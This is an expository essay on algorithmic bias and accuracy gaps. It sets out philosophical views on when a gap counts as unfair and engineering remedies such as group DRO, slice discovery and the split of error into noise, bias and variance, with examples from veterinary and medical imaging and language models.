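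They then used English test sentences to compare 13 language models of an older type, trained to fill in missing words. They measured in three ways how strongly each model linked "he" or "she" to 60 occupations. They measured performance by comparing the words each model chose to fill a blank in a sentence with the words that men and women had chosen. Models with stronger stereotypes did not reliably have larger performance gaps between men and women. One version of RoBERTa was among the most stereotyped models on one measure, but had the smallest gap on one performance score and the second smallest on the other.

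The experiment is weaker evidence than the thought experiment. It covered only thirteen models, and every gap was under two points, so there was little variation for stereotyping to explain. The three stereotyping measures often differed on which models were worst, and Cabello and colleagues report the direction of each correlation but not its size. Still, fixing one problem may not fix the other. If a developer announces that it has reduced gender bias, women who use the model can't tell from the announcement whether it now works better for them.

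### When precision helps the developer

Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, agree that the current confusion over the word "bias" makes it harder to deal with clear cases of discrimination. But they think the obvious remedy, saying which kind of bias one means, has dangers of its own.

The neutral definition, on which a bias is any deviation from a standard, could give companies a way to dismiss complaints about injustice. Every useful algorithm deviates from some standard, so on this definition no algorithm could be free of bias. When members of the public demand an end to algorithmic bias, they usually mean an end to prejudice and injustice, but a company that wanted to resist could reply that they don't understand the mathematics and are asking for the impossible. Danks and London, who defend the neutral definition, do not want this result. Edenberg and Wood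 accept that most people who draw such distinctions want algorithms to meet moral standards, but they worry about how others will use the distinctions.

Naming the source of a bias can also shift the blame. In 2022 the company Prisma Labs added a feature to its photo app, Lensa, that turned users' selfies into artistic portraits. One reporter, an Asian woman, received topless and sexualised pictures, while her male colleagues became astronauts and warriors. The company made such images harder to produce and said on its website that the underlying model had learned from unfiltered internet content and so reflected the biases of the people who made that content. Edenberg and Wood reply that somebody chose to train on it, and that the result was foreseeable.

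The Lensa case supports only their point about blame. Prisma Labs admitted to "societal biases", using the word in its moral rather than neutral sense, but placed those biases in society at large. Keeping the word for wrongs to people would not have prevented that reply. Anyone who alleges bias therefore also needs to say who could have prevented the harm. It is true that the problem came from the training data, but that answer leaves out the people who chose the data.

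Edenberg and Wood also consider dropping "bias" and talking about justice instead. They prefer this idea but see the same risk that developers could use endless arguments about what justice requires as an excuse for doing nothing. They propose starting with cases that any reasonable view of justice would condemn, such as racial discrimination.

### Whether everyone must be able to accept the charge

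*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (2025) turns a similar idea into a strict condition. The paper first describes a thin sense of "bias", in which an algorithm is biased if its predictions are more accurate for some classes than for others. Bias in this sense is just a subgroup accuracy gap, and it doesn't imply that anyone should act. In the moral sense, an algorithm is biased only if the gap would make it wrong in some way to use the algorithm on everyone. Calling an algorithm biased in this sense amounts to demanding that someone improve it, restrict its use or compensate the people it failed.

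The paper argues that people who have power over others, or are trying to exert it, may make such demands only if nobody could reasonably reject them. This covers legislators, ethics committees, activists and people who write official guidelines. The paper holds that imposing a demand others could reasonably reject would be authoritarian, because it treats them as people to push around. Disagreement counts as reasonable only if it would survive even when both sides reasoned flawlessly, had equally good evidence and wanted to do the right thing. A chief executive who decides that the company's own program is too biased to release does not have to meet the condition, since that decision imposes nothing on anyone else.

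The main example is screening for diabetic eye disease. Suppose trained human graders catch 90% of serious cases, while an algorithm catches 97% in ethnic group M and 100% in everyone else. A strict egalitarian will say the algorithm is wrong because it creates an inequality. Someone who thinks justice only requires good enough care for all will see nothing wrong, because members of M are better off than they were with human graders. If both positions are reasonable, a regulator should not call this algorithm biased.

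Suppose that the algorithm catches only 89% of cases in group M. Doctors can already catch 90%, so they owe every patient at least that. The paper goes through egalitarian, utilitarian, libertarian and other theories of justice and concludes that using the algorithm on everyone would be wrong under all of them. On the libertarian view, patients expect at least the usual standard of care, so giving them less without telling them is a form of deception. In this case, the regulator may call the algorithm biased.

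Another version of the example adds background injustice. Members of M make up at least 20% of people with diabetes but only 7.3% of referrals to specialists, partly because discrimination has pushed many of them into insecure work, where they can't afford time off for screening. The 97% algorithm refers more of them than the graders did, but it increases referrals for everyone else by more, so M's share of referrals falls to 7.1%. The paper argues that people could still reasonably deny that using the algorithm is wrong, because a diagnostic tool is not responsible for fixing discrimination at work.

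The condition makes "bias" depend mostly on whether a group's care falls below a minimum. An algorithm that caught 91% of cases in group M and 100% elsewhere would probably not be called biased, even if its developer could have closed the gap cheaply and chose not to. Patients in M might well consider this unfair. But the condition could cover people who are not a social group, such as those who need a rare drug, if a program's answers about the drug fell below the standard of care.

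Another objection is that shared moral views may be unjust. Benton raises it in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, against Reuben Binns's earlier proposal to use public reason to deal with bias in machine learning. Benton argues that a society needs instead to audit its own implicit moral assumptions. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* partly avoids this objection, because its standard is what people could accept if they reasoned flawlessly, not what they accept now. But a real committee has to guess what flawless reasoners would accept, and its guesses may contain the assumptions that Benton wants to audit.

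### Whether a gap can wrong a dog

Dog breeds are a hard test for the narrow view because an error can do serious harm without any person being the victim. The X-ray program described earlier is right on 60% of bulldogs and 95% of other dogs. Anyone who calls it unfair has to say whom it wrongs. That could be the dog or the owner, or it may wrong no one.

A vet who trusts the program's wrong reading of an X-ray may harm a bulldog by giving it heart drugs it doesn't need or by leaving its heart disease untreated. If the vet could have read the X-ray better without the program, the bulldog received worse care than it should have. But its care would have been just as bad if the program had also misread Labradors' X-rays, so "substandard care" describes the wrong better than "unfairness" does.

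Calling the gap itself unfair assumes that a bulldog has a claim to be treated as well as other dogs, and philosophers disagree about whether animals have claims of justice at all. Edenberg and Wood rely on John Rawls, who described justice as fair terms of cooperation between free and equal persons, and dogs are not parties to such terms. Other philosophers, including Martha Nussbaum, hold that humans do owe animals justice, and Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals are members of the political communities they live in. If they are right, "unfair to bulldogs" could be literally true, and keeping the word for wrongs to people would be arbitrary. But one would still need a further argument to show that justice requires equal accuracy for every breed and not just decent care for every dog.

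The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness concludes that the term has no special moral meaning and refers to ordinary fairness where algorithms are in use. This gives some reason to doubt an evaluator who says that a fairness score uses "fairness" only in a technical sense. If the entry is right, an evaluator who reports that a program is unfair to bulldogs has taken a side, probably without intending to, on whether anyone can be unfair to a dog.

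Breed also lacks most of what makes race or dialect morally important. Bulldogs do not know that anyone ranks them below Labradors, and an inaccurate reading does not add to a history of contempt for them. Breed bans are a partial exception. If a program wrongly labelled a dog as a banned breed, the dog could be killed, partly because of that breed's reputation.

Owners have a different complaint, which is that they pay for a reading and usually can't find out that it is less reliable for their breed. None of the 19 imaging vendors in Brundage's audit disclosed which breeds were in its training data. A vendor that knew about a large gap and hid it would wrong both the owner and the vet by deceiving them, which even the libertarian in the eye-screening example would condemn. The gap could also become unfair between owners if breed worked as surnames did in Toronto, with bulldogs belonging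 mostly to members of one disadvantaged group. A test on X-rays can't reveal that, because it contains no information about the owners.

Sometimes an accuracy gap wrongs nobody. The program that marks points on cats' faces had an error more than three times as large for Oriental Shorthairs as for British Shorthairs. As long as nobody uses the points to make decisions about a cat, the gap has no victim, and "accuracy gap" describes it fully. If a clinic used the points to decide which cats needed pain relief, an Oriental Shorthair could suffer because of the error. It would have the same complaint as the bulldog, and that complaint would not depend on how accurate the program was for other cats.

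## The case for treating gaps as robustness and long-tail errors

On the engineering view, an accuracy gap is a failure to generalise to cases that were rare in the training data or looked different from most of it. The remedy is to find the cases where the system fails and correct its errors on them, whether they involve a breed, a dialect or a drug. An engineer can therefore try to make an X-ray program more accurate on bulldogs without deciding whether a dog can be treated unfairly. The view depends on the empirical claim that such different gaps have similar causes and respond to similar repairs.

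### Why systems learn rare cases badly

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the examples. If group $g$ makes up a share $\alpha_g$ of the data and has average loss $L_g(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, training minimises

$$L(\theta)=\sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\theta)$$

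Suppose bulldogs make up 4% of the training X-rays. Cutting the error rate on bulldogs by ten percentage points lowers the overall error rate by 0.4 points. Cutting the error rate on all other dogs by 0.42 points has the same effect. If the program can't do both, ordinary training will usually favour the other dogs.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example. A model has to give everyone the same number, but one group of users needs −1 and the other needs 1, and the loss is the distance from the number a user needs. If 90% of users need −1, answering −1 has an average loss of 0.2, while answering 0 has an average loss of 1. Ordinary training therefore gives the larger group exactly what it needs and ignores the smaller one, and would do so even if the larger group made up only 51% of users.

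Language models have a similar problem with rare facts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* explains that the expected adjustment a fact makes to a model during training is proportional to how often the fact appears, and that later adjustments from common material often overwrite it. A model can also reduce its loss by learning a likely guess instead of the fact. For example, it may learn that a person born in 18th-century France was probably a peasant, and give that answer about someone who wasn't. Other parts of the system add to the problem. The software that splits text into pieces for the model breaks rare names into many fragments, and the usual ways of generating text discard improbable words, which sometimes include the correct one.

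Researchers define rare facts by how often they appear in text, an approach that Kandpal and colleagues (2023) and Mallen and colleagues (2023) helped to establish. *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (Yi, Lever and colleagues, 2025) applied it to medicine by counting how many papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, mention both halves of a fact, such as a disease and its treatment. BioMedLM, a language model trained mainly on PubMed, was 22.86% less accurate, in relative terms, on facts found in fewer than ten papers than on facts found in at least 1,000. The rare facts made up about four-fifths of the test questions.

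Rarity may not explain all of this gap. Yi and colleagues also tried writing the missing facts directly into the model. The best method made BioMedLM much more accurate on rare facts, but the model was still 16.15% less accurate on them than on common ones. Yi and colleagues think a key reason is that many of the rare facts concerned questions with several correct answers, which the models answered less accurately. Supplying more documents might therefore close only part of the gap.

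### Training for the worst-served group

If averaging causes the neglect, engineers can train for something other than the average. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group has the largest loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a practical way to do this for large neural networks. Each group has a weight $q_g$, and the weights add up to 1. Training repeats these steps:

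1. Choose a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Calculate the loss $\ell$ on that example and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose bulldogs and other dogs each start with a weight of 0.5, and $\eta$ is 0.1. A bulldog X-ray with a loss of 2 raises the bulldogs' weight to 0.55. If the next X-ray is of a Labrador, with a loss of 0.1, the bulldogs' weight falls by only about 0.002. As long as the program does worse on bulldogs, their weight tends to rise and their X-rays change the model more.

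Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water, so a network can do well on average by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
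|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong regularisation | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong regularisation | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, strong regularisation, adjusted for group size | 93.7% | 90.5% |

Group DRO alone helped on Waterbirds but made almost no difference on two other tasks. A large network can fit every training example perfectly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO, which minimises the largest group loss, has almost nothing left to improve. The network fails only on new images, because it has memorised the rare examples without learning what they have in common.

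Regularisation limits how closely a model can fit its training data, here by penalising large values of $\theta$. A network that can no longer fit all the data has to do worse on some of it. Under ordinary training this was the smallest group, and worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%, whereas under group DRO it rose to 84.6%. The adjustment in the last row adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant the engineer chooses. This makes training concentrate more on small groups, where performance on new cases usually falls furthest below performance in training.

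Sagawa and colleagues ran the same algorithm on celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the rarest group was blond men. With strong regularisation, worst-group accuracy was 37.8% under ordinary training and 86.7% under group DRO. This is good evidence for the engineering view, because the same method narrowed gaps affecting both men and ducks. But the method needs a group label for every training example, and engineers have to know in advance which groups matter. It can also reduce average accuracy, as the last row of the table shows.

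### The same objective from a theory of justice

Hashimoto and colleagues reached almost the same objective a year earlier, starting from a concern about fairness. (Tatsunori Hashimoto and Percy Liang co-wrote both that paper and the one on group DRO.) They define unfairness as high overall accuracy with low accuracy for a minority. They treat accuracy as a resource that a system distributes among its users, and apply John Rawls's difference principle, which they describe as maximising the welfare of the worst-off group. If welfare means low loss, this amounts to minimising the largest group loss.

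Their method does not need group labels, which matters because many online services don't know their users' demographics. It protects against every way of reweighting the data, up to a limit. Consider a group that makes up a fifth of users. Multiplying its members' weights by five and everyone else's by zero turns the data into that group alone. If the limit allows this reweighting, the loss under the worst reweighting is at least as high as the group's own loss. An engineer who reduces the first therefore puts a lower ceiling on the second, without knowing who belongs to the group. For a smallest group with share $\alpha$, the necessary limit, on a standard measure of distance between distributions, is

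$$r=\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)^2$$

For a group that makes up a fifth of users, $r$ is 16. In practice, training ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold and penalises the others by the square of the amount by which their loss exceeds it.

Hashimoto and colleagues also showed in a simulation how a small disadvantage can grow. Two groups began with 1,000 users each, and the system was almost equally accurate for both. Users left each group at a rate equal to the system's error rate for that group. By chance, one group lost slightly more users, so the retrained system became slightly less accurate for that group and more of its users left. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, that group had almost disappeared from the data. With the robust method, both groups stayed and accuracy held at about 80%.

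They then tested an autocomplete program with 1,000 crowdworkers, who copied out tweets written in either African American English or standard American English. They used the workers' answers to estimate what would happen as users left or stayed. The robust method raised median satisfaction for African American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would keep using the program from 70% to 85%. These results are only suggestive, because the workers were assigned a dialect instead of writing in their own, and the changes over time were simulated.

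Robust training can serve a fairness goal, but it protects whichever examples have high losses, and these may not belong to a disadvantaged group. They may be noise, or hard cases from a group that the system otherwise serves well. For this reason Hashimoto and colleagues call their approach unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the people with high losses may not be those who have suffered discrimination. These are the decisions that most worry people who write about algorithmic bias.

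### Groups that nobody has named

Engineers often don't know which groups to protect. A medical dataset may record age and sex but not the feature that makes a scan hard to read. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A single label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of case, and the system does badly on some of them.

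Their main example is a program that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with a collapsed lung a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without one. Assigning scores at random would give an AUC of about 0.5.

| Collapsed-lung cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

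A program for detecting collapsed lungs had apparently learned to look for chest drains, the usual treatment, which were present in 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set. It therefore worked best on patients whom doctors had already treated, and worst on untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger. A demographic breakdown would probably not have revealed this. A second program, for hip fractures, found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

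Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. First, experts can list the important kinds of case in advance and label the test set accordingly, which is how the subtle fractures were identified. This takes a lot of work and misses any kind the experts forget. Second, an expert can look through the program's mistakes for a pattern, as a radiologist did with the chest drains. Third, software can search for groups of similar cases with a high error rate, a method researchers now call slice discovery.

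A typical slice discovery program converts each test image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar images have similar lists. It then sorts the images into clusters, often taking the model's predictions or errors into account, and shows the ones with the worst results to a person, who tries to say what the images have in common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the collapsed-lung cases. In the cluster with few errors, 84% of patients had a drain, compared with 17% in the cluster with many, so a radiologist could probably have spotted the pattern. The same method failed on a set of bone and joint X-rays, where the clusters hardly differed in the features that mattered.

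### How well the searches work

Newer methods find large gaps that don't show up when data is sliced by recorded attributes. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) ran a version of Domino, a slice discovery program, on chest X-rays. It found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were at around 90%. Slicing by the 20 recorded attributes, including age and sex, revealed no groups with accuracy that low, and the groups Domino found did not correspond to demographic groups.

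In their most dramatic result, Domino found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant skin lesions on which the classifier's accuracy was only 5%, so the classifier must have called well over 600 benign lesions malignant. But Domino uses the classifier's predictions to form its groups, and Bissoto and colleagues gave those predictions a lot of weight in this run. The group may therefore be partly a collection of false alarms, which would have very low accuracy whether or not the lesions had anything else in common.

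A fairer test is whether a program can recover failing groups that researchers already know about. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared their method with five others on four datasets. For each known group, they took the best-matching discovered slice and counted how many of its ten most typical images belonged to the group. On Waterbirds, Domino averaged between 53% and 72%, depending on the classifier, and another program, Spotlight, never averaged more than 5%. CB-SLICE scored between 78% and 100% across the four datasets. However, it works only with classifiers that first predict features a person can name, such as a bird's size, and it needs training images with those features labelled. Known groups also tend to be easy to find. *GH-ESD* (2025) observes that existing benchmarks mostly rely on simplified patterns like the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

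Even Waterbirds is less simple than it looks. Konforti and colleagues found that their classifier was right about roughly 80% of landbirds on water. One slice of its mistakes consisted of landbirds it had wrongly judged to be medium-sized, a size that in this dataset nearly always means a waterbird. An engineer who knew only about the backgrounds would have missed this pattern.

People can also misunderstand a slice after a program has found it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed slices to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object detector was failing. They counted a description as correct if the detector did at least 20 percentage points worse on new images that matched it. Descriptions based on Domino's slices were correct 73% of the time, compared with 49% for another program and 35% for a random selection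 of mistakes. Only Domino's advantage over the random selection was statistically significant. Students were no more likely to be correct when a slice's images fitted a single description well. This may be because a program that looks for errors can pick out the snowy photographs that the detector got wrong and leave out the ones it got right.

Chance can also produce gaps. Someone who scores a program on 120 breeds will find a worst breed even if the program is equally good on all of them. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) examined a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that had correctly answered about half of 115 questions on long documents. A slice search found a group of questions with a 93% error rate. The researchers then tested 41 simple properties of the questions, such as length and subject, and found none that was linked to errors more strongly than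 shuffled labels would be. In a related analysis, the difference in error rates linked to one property was 36 points in the first half of the data and 5 points in the second.

This doesn't show that the model's errors were random. Repantis and colleagues calculated that, with so few questions, their test would have detected a true gap of 15 points less than 4% of the time. The gap would have had to be about 46 points for the test to detect it four times out of five. An engineer with a test set this small can't reliably tell a real 15-point gap from chance.

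*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) points out that a model's embeddings may hide the differences that cause its errors, because training teaches the model to ignore differences in scanners or image processing. The study grouped chest X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail each image contained. AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size, in some cases nearly twice as much. Again, age and sex did not readily explain the differences.

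Based on these studies, slice discovery is a good way to generate hypotheses about where a model fails, but an engineer still has to describe each slice and test the description on new data.

### Why some people's cases are rare

Critics object that the robustness view explains what happens to rare cases but not why they are rare. Waterbirds on land are rare because researchers built the dataset that way, and nobody objects to that. Recordings of a dialect may be rare because a company recorded only people near its offices, or because speakers of the dialect gave up on a product that kept misunderstanding them. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* notes that models do especially badly on the history of communities whose records were digitised late or unevenly. Blodgett and colleagues complained that research on African American English often presents the dialect as just another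 difficult kind of text, which is also how group DRO treats it.

Engineers can reply that they don't need to know why a gap arose before repairing it. Someone whose phone mishears them needs a better transcript, and more recordings will probably help whatever caused the shortage. Engineers can also work out which recordings to collect. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a simplified mathematical model to calculate how accuracy depends on the mix of groups in the training data. Equal numbers from every group gave an average accuracy across groups of 92.1%, but a tenth of the 117,649 mixes they examined reached at least 91.8%, including some that were far from equal. Their experiments with images and text gave similar results. A company may therefore be able to close most of a gap without collecting as much data on a small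 group as on a large one. *HiBug2* (2025) also reports that fixing one failing slice of the data, using only 20 matching images, improved accuracy on related slices.

The engineers can add that they do investigate causes when the cause affects the repair. Hashimoto and colleagues modeled how dissatisfied users leave because their departure makes the gap grow. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that in the bone and joint X-rays, only 60% of the cases with degenerative joint disease were correctly labeled "abnormal", perhaps because radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. Adding more X-rays with the same faulty labels would not have fixed this. Similarly, if the people who label tweets mistake a dialect for abuse, collecting more of their labels will teach a program the same mistake.

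This is a good answer to the charge that engineers ignore causes, but it doesn't tell them which gap to fix first. Group DRO ranks groups by loss, so it would give treated and untreated patients the same priority if the program did equally badly on both. A team that has found ten failing slices and can fix only two needs another way to choose. It could consider the likely harm and, when the slices are groups of people, whether the company's own choices made their cases rare. An engineer can't learn that second fact from the error rates.

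## Whether an accuracy gap shows a fault in the model

Robust training and slice discovery are worth the effort only if a model could do better on the cases it gets wrong, which isn't always possible. If one breed's X-rays contain less information about disease than another's, even the best possible model will make more mistakes on that breed. Before blaming a model for a gap, an evaluator needs some idea of how well the best possible model would do on the same X-rays.

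### A gap without a fault

Suppose a program checks X-rays of two dog breeds for heart disease, and each X-ray is either clear or ambiguous. In both breeds, 10% of the dogs with clear X-rays are ill, as are 50% of the dogs with ambiguous ones. But 90% of the first breed's X-rays are clear, compared with 50% of the second's.

The best possible program calls every dog with a clear X-ray healthy, and is wrong about 10% of them. On ambiguous X-rays it is wrong half the time, whatever it answers. Its error rates are

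$$\text{Breed one: } 0.9 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 14\%$$

$$\text{Breed two: } 0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 50\% = 30\%$$

These figures are each breed's Bayes error, the lowest error any predictor could achieve with the information it receives. The gap is 16 percentage points even though nothing is wrong with the program. If the evaluator instead compares breed two with a sample of breed one in which half the X-rays are ambiguous, the gap disappears because both error rates are 30%.

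Other fairness metrics have the same problem. Suppose the program labels every dog with an ambiguous X-ray as ill, which leaves its accuracy unchanged. It then catches 83% of the ill dogs in breed two but only 36% in breed one. It also wrongly flags 36% of the healthy dogs in breed two and 6% in breed one. An evaluator who looked only at missed disease would conclude that the program was unfair to breed one, even though it is more accurate on that breed.

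*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a single cut-off for everyone usually produces different error rates when risk is spread differently in each group. A similar problem affects a standard test for discrimination in lending. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, imagine a bank that lends to anyone at least 90% likely to repay. White applicants are either 95% or 50% likely to repay, and Black applicants either 99% or 50%. White borrowers then repay 95% of the time and Black borrowers 99%. Under the test, the higher repayment rate would count as evidence that the bank demanded more of Black applicants, although it applied one rule to everybody.

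Accuracy gaps can arise partly because a condition is more common in some groups than in others. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a search for patient groups in which a program that detects enlarged hearts performs poorly. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the groups, but the share of patients with an enlarged heart also ranged from 8% to 61%, which may explain some of the difference. Only one group had a significantly different AUC, a measure that does not depend on how common the condition is. An engineer looking for a fault should start with that group, where the program caught 98% of the enlarged hearts but cleared fewer than 2% of the normal ones, so it flagged almost everyone as having an enlarged heart.

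### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a gap into three parts. They imagine training the same algorithm many times, each time on a different random sample of data, and taking the majority vote as its typical answer. The noise is the Bayes error. The bias is the error that arises because the typical answer differs from the best possible one. The variance is the error that arises because individual trained models differ from the typical answer. For group $a$, the expected error is

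$$\text{error}_a = N_a + B_a + V_a$$

and the gap between two groups is

$$\left|(N_0-N_1)+(B_0-B_1)+(V_0-V_1)\right|$$

(For yes-or-no predictions, the noise and variance terms include weights, because a chance departure from a wrong answer produces the right one.)

Suppose a program is wrong about 8% of one breed and 20% of another:

| | Breed one | Breed two | Difference | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
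| Noise | 5% | 9% | 4 points | Measure something new, such as an ultrasound |
| Bias | 2% | 4% | 2 points | Use a model that can fit both breeds |
| Variance | 1% | 7% | 6 points | Collect more X-rays of breed two |
| Total | 8% | 20% | 12 points | |

With unlimited X-rays, the variance would disappear, leaving error rates of 7% and 13%. A sufficiently flexible model would reduce these to 5% and 9%. The remaining four-point gap would persist until someone measured something new. The word "bias" is confusing here because an evaluator who calls every gap bias would report 12 points of it, while a statistician would report only the two points that the more flexible model would remove.

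Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected error in both unless it receives more information or has more bias or variance than the best possible model. The best possible model has no bias or variance, so the gap in its error equals the difference in noise. Without more information, only extra error can close that gap. In the example, the developer would have to raise breed one's error from 5% to 9%, which is levelling down.

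A difference in noise can still be somebody's fault, because noise depends on the inputs, which somebody chose. A program given only X-rays may inevitably misjudge some healthy flat-faced dogs whose hearts look enlarged. A vet with an ultrasound machine could avoid those errors.

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) gives similar examples from human medicine. Breast tissue can obscure a chest X-ray, and abdominal ultrasound images of obese patients tend to be poorer. The paper also discusses a study by Larrazabal and colleagues, in which programs trained only on women's chest X-rays still did worse on women than on men at detecting some conditions, including collapsed lungs. More X-rays of women would probably not have closed that gap. Petersen and colleagues think that nearly equal performance is often achievable without making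 any group worse off, but that it may require different measurements or changes in clinical practice.

### What happened when researchers looked for the cause

Chen and colleagues tried their method on three datasets and found a different mixture of causes in each.

In the simplest case, a program predicted the star ratings of 13,244 book reviews from their text. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The program's mean squared error (the average squared difference between the predicted and actual rating) was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. Chen and colleagues then held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added reviews of women's books. As the number of reviews of women's books approached 1,939, the error for women's books fell far below the error for men's, so a shortage of data was probably the main cause of the original gap.

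The second program used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and it made more mistakes about men. Every method Chen and colleagues used to estimate noise gave a higher figure for men. This is plausible, since 30% of the men earned that much, compared with about 10% of the women. Always predicting "no" would therefore give an error rate about three times as high for men. The difference in earnings may also help explain why the income classifier that Li and colleagues tested was more accurate for women.

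But the program also missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men, a difference that shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 records to 10,000. Among managers, it missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the records may explain pay better for male managers than for female managers, in which case finer job categories might help.

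The third program read notes on 25,879 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital and predicted which would die there. White patients made up about 71% of the patients but did not have the lowest error rate. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates, 10.9% and 10.3%, yet the program's error rates for them differed greatly. So neither the size of a group nor its death rate fully explained the gaps. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Chen and colleagues estimated that more notes would not improve predictions for these patients and recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

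The book result is the most convincing, because Chen and colleagues added data and watched the gap change. Their forecasts of the effect of unlimited data depend on extending a curve beyond the data they had. When they tried this on artificial data with a known noise level, they found it hard to recover that level.

Their advice to collect more data assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old. Getting more data from the same source is often impossible, and data from elsewhere can lower accuracy for a subgroup. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) used intensive care records from 12 US hospitals. (Irene Chen co-wrote both papers.) They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital and then added 1,000 from another. The best choice of second hospital raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2% on average, and the worst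 lowered it by 4.1%.

Tan and colleagues found that adding training data from the hospital with the most patients from a group did not reliably help that group, and neither did adding data from the hospital whose patients were most similar. Accuracy tended to improve when the new data brought the share of patients predicted to have the outcome closer to the share who actually had it. Some of the groups were small, so chance probably accounts for part of the variation. Even so, an engineer can't assume that adding more patients from a group to the training set will shrink that group's accuracy gap.

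### Which parts an evaluator can measure

Variance is the easiest part to estimate, because an engineer can train a model on many random samples of the data and see how much its predictions change. Noise and bias are much harder to estimate for complicated inputs such as X-rays, because nobody knows what the best possible predictor would predict.

The income data show how inaccurate estimates of noise can be. One of the methods that Chen and colleagues used put the noise for men at no more than 4%, and another put it at no less than 10%, so at least one of them must be wrong. The only consistent result across the methods was that the figure was higher for men than for women.

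A model's bias can also be mistaken for noise. *Position* (2025), a paper on measuring uncertainty, shows that when a model learns to estimate the noise along with the answer, its systematic errors inflate the noise estimate. A program that fits bulldogs badly could therefore make them look naturally hard to diagnose.

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and blame a model for noise that no model could remove. The audit tool presented in *FairTree* (2026) could lead to this mistake. It sorts gaps between groups into bias and variance. It measures variance by how widely a model's errors scatter, and treats wider scatter in one group as a sign that the model has learned that group's features less well. But errors also scatter widely when the outcome is hard to predict.

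### How the groups differ

An evaluator who can't measure the noise may still know something about how the groups differ. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues describe four simple kinds of difference and work out which fairness criteria the best possible predictor is sure to meet under each.

They concentrate on two criteria, sufficiency and separation. Sufficiency requires a given score to mean the same risk in every group. It is looser than calibration within groups, because the risk doesn't have to equal the score. Separation requires the ill members of every group to have the same distribution of scores, and likewise for the healthy members. A predictor that satisfies separation also satisfies equalized odds.

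| Kind of difference | What differs between groups | What stays the same | Criterion met if the predictor doesn't know the group | Criterion met if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The risk that goes with given inputs | Sufficiency | Sufficiency |
| Outcome shift | The risk that goes with given inputs | The mix of inputs | Neither | Sufficiency |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is | What cases with each outcome look like | Separation | Sufficiency |
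| Presentation shift | What cases with each outcome look like | How common the outcome is | Neither | Sufficiency |

Covariate and outcome shift apply when the inputs help cause the outcome, as smoking helps cause lung disease. Label and presentation shift apply when the outcome causes the inputs, as heart disease changes an X-ray. The example with clear and ambiguous X-rays has the mathematical form of a covariate shift, because each kind of X-ray indicates the same risk in both breeds. Real breeds are more complicated, because healthy flat-faced dogs can look ill on an X-ray. This is presentation shift, so a program needs to know the breed to read their X-rays as well as possible.

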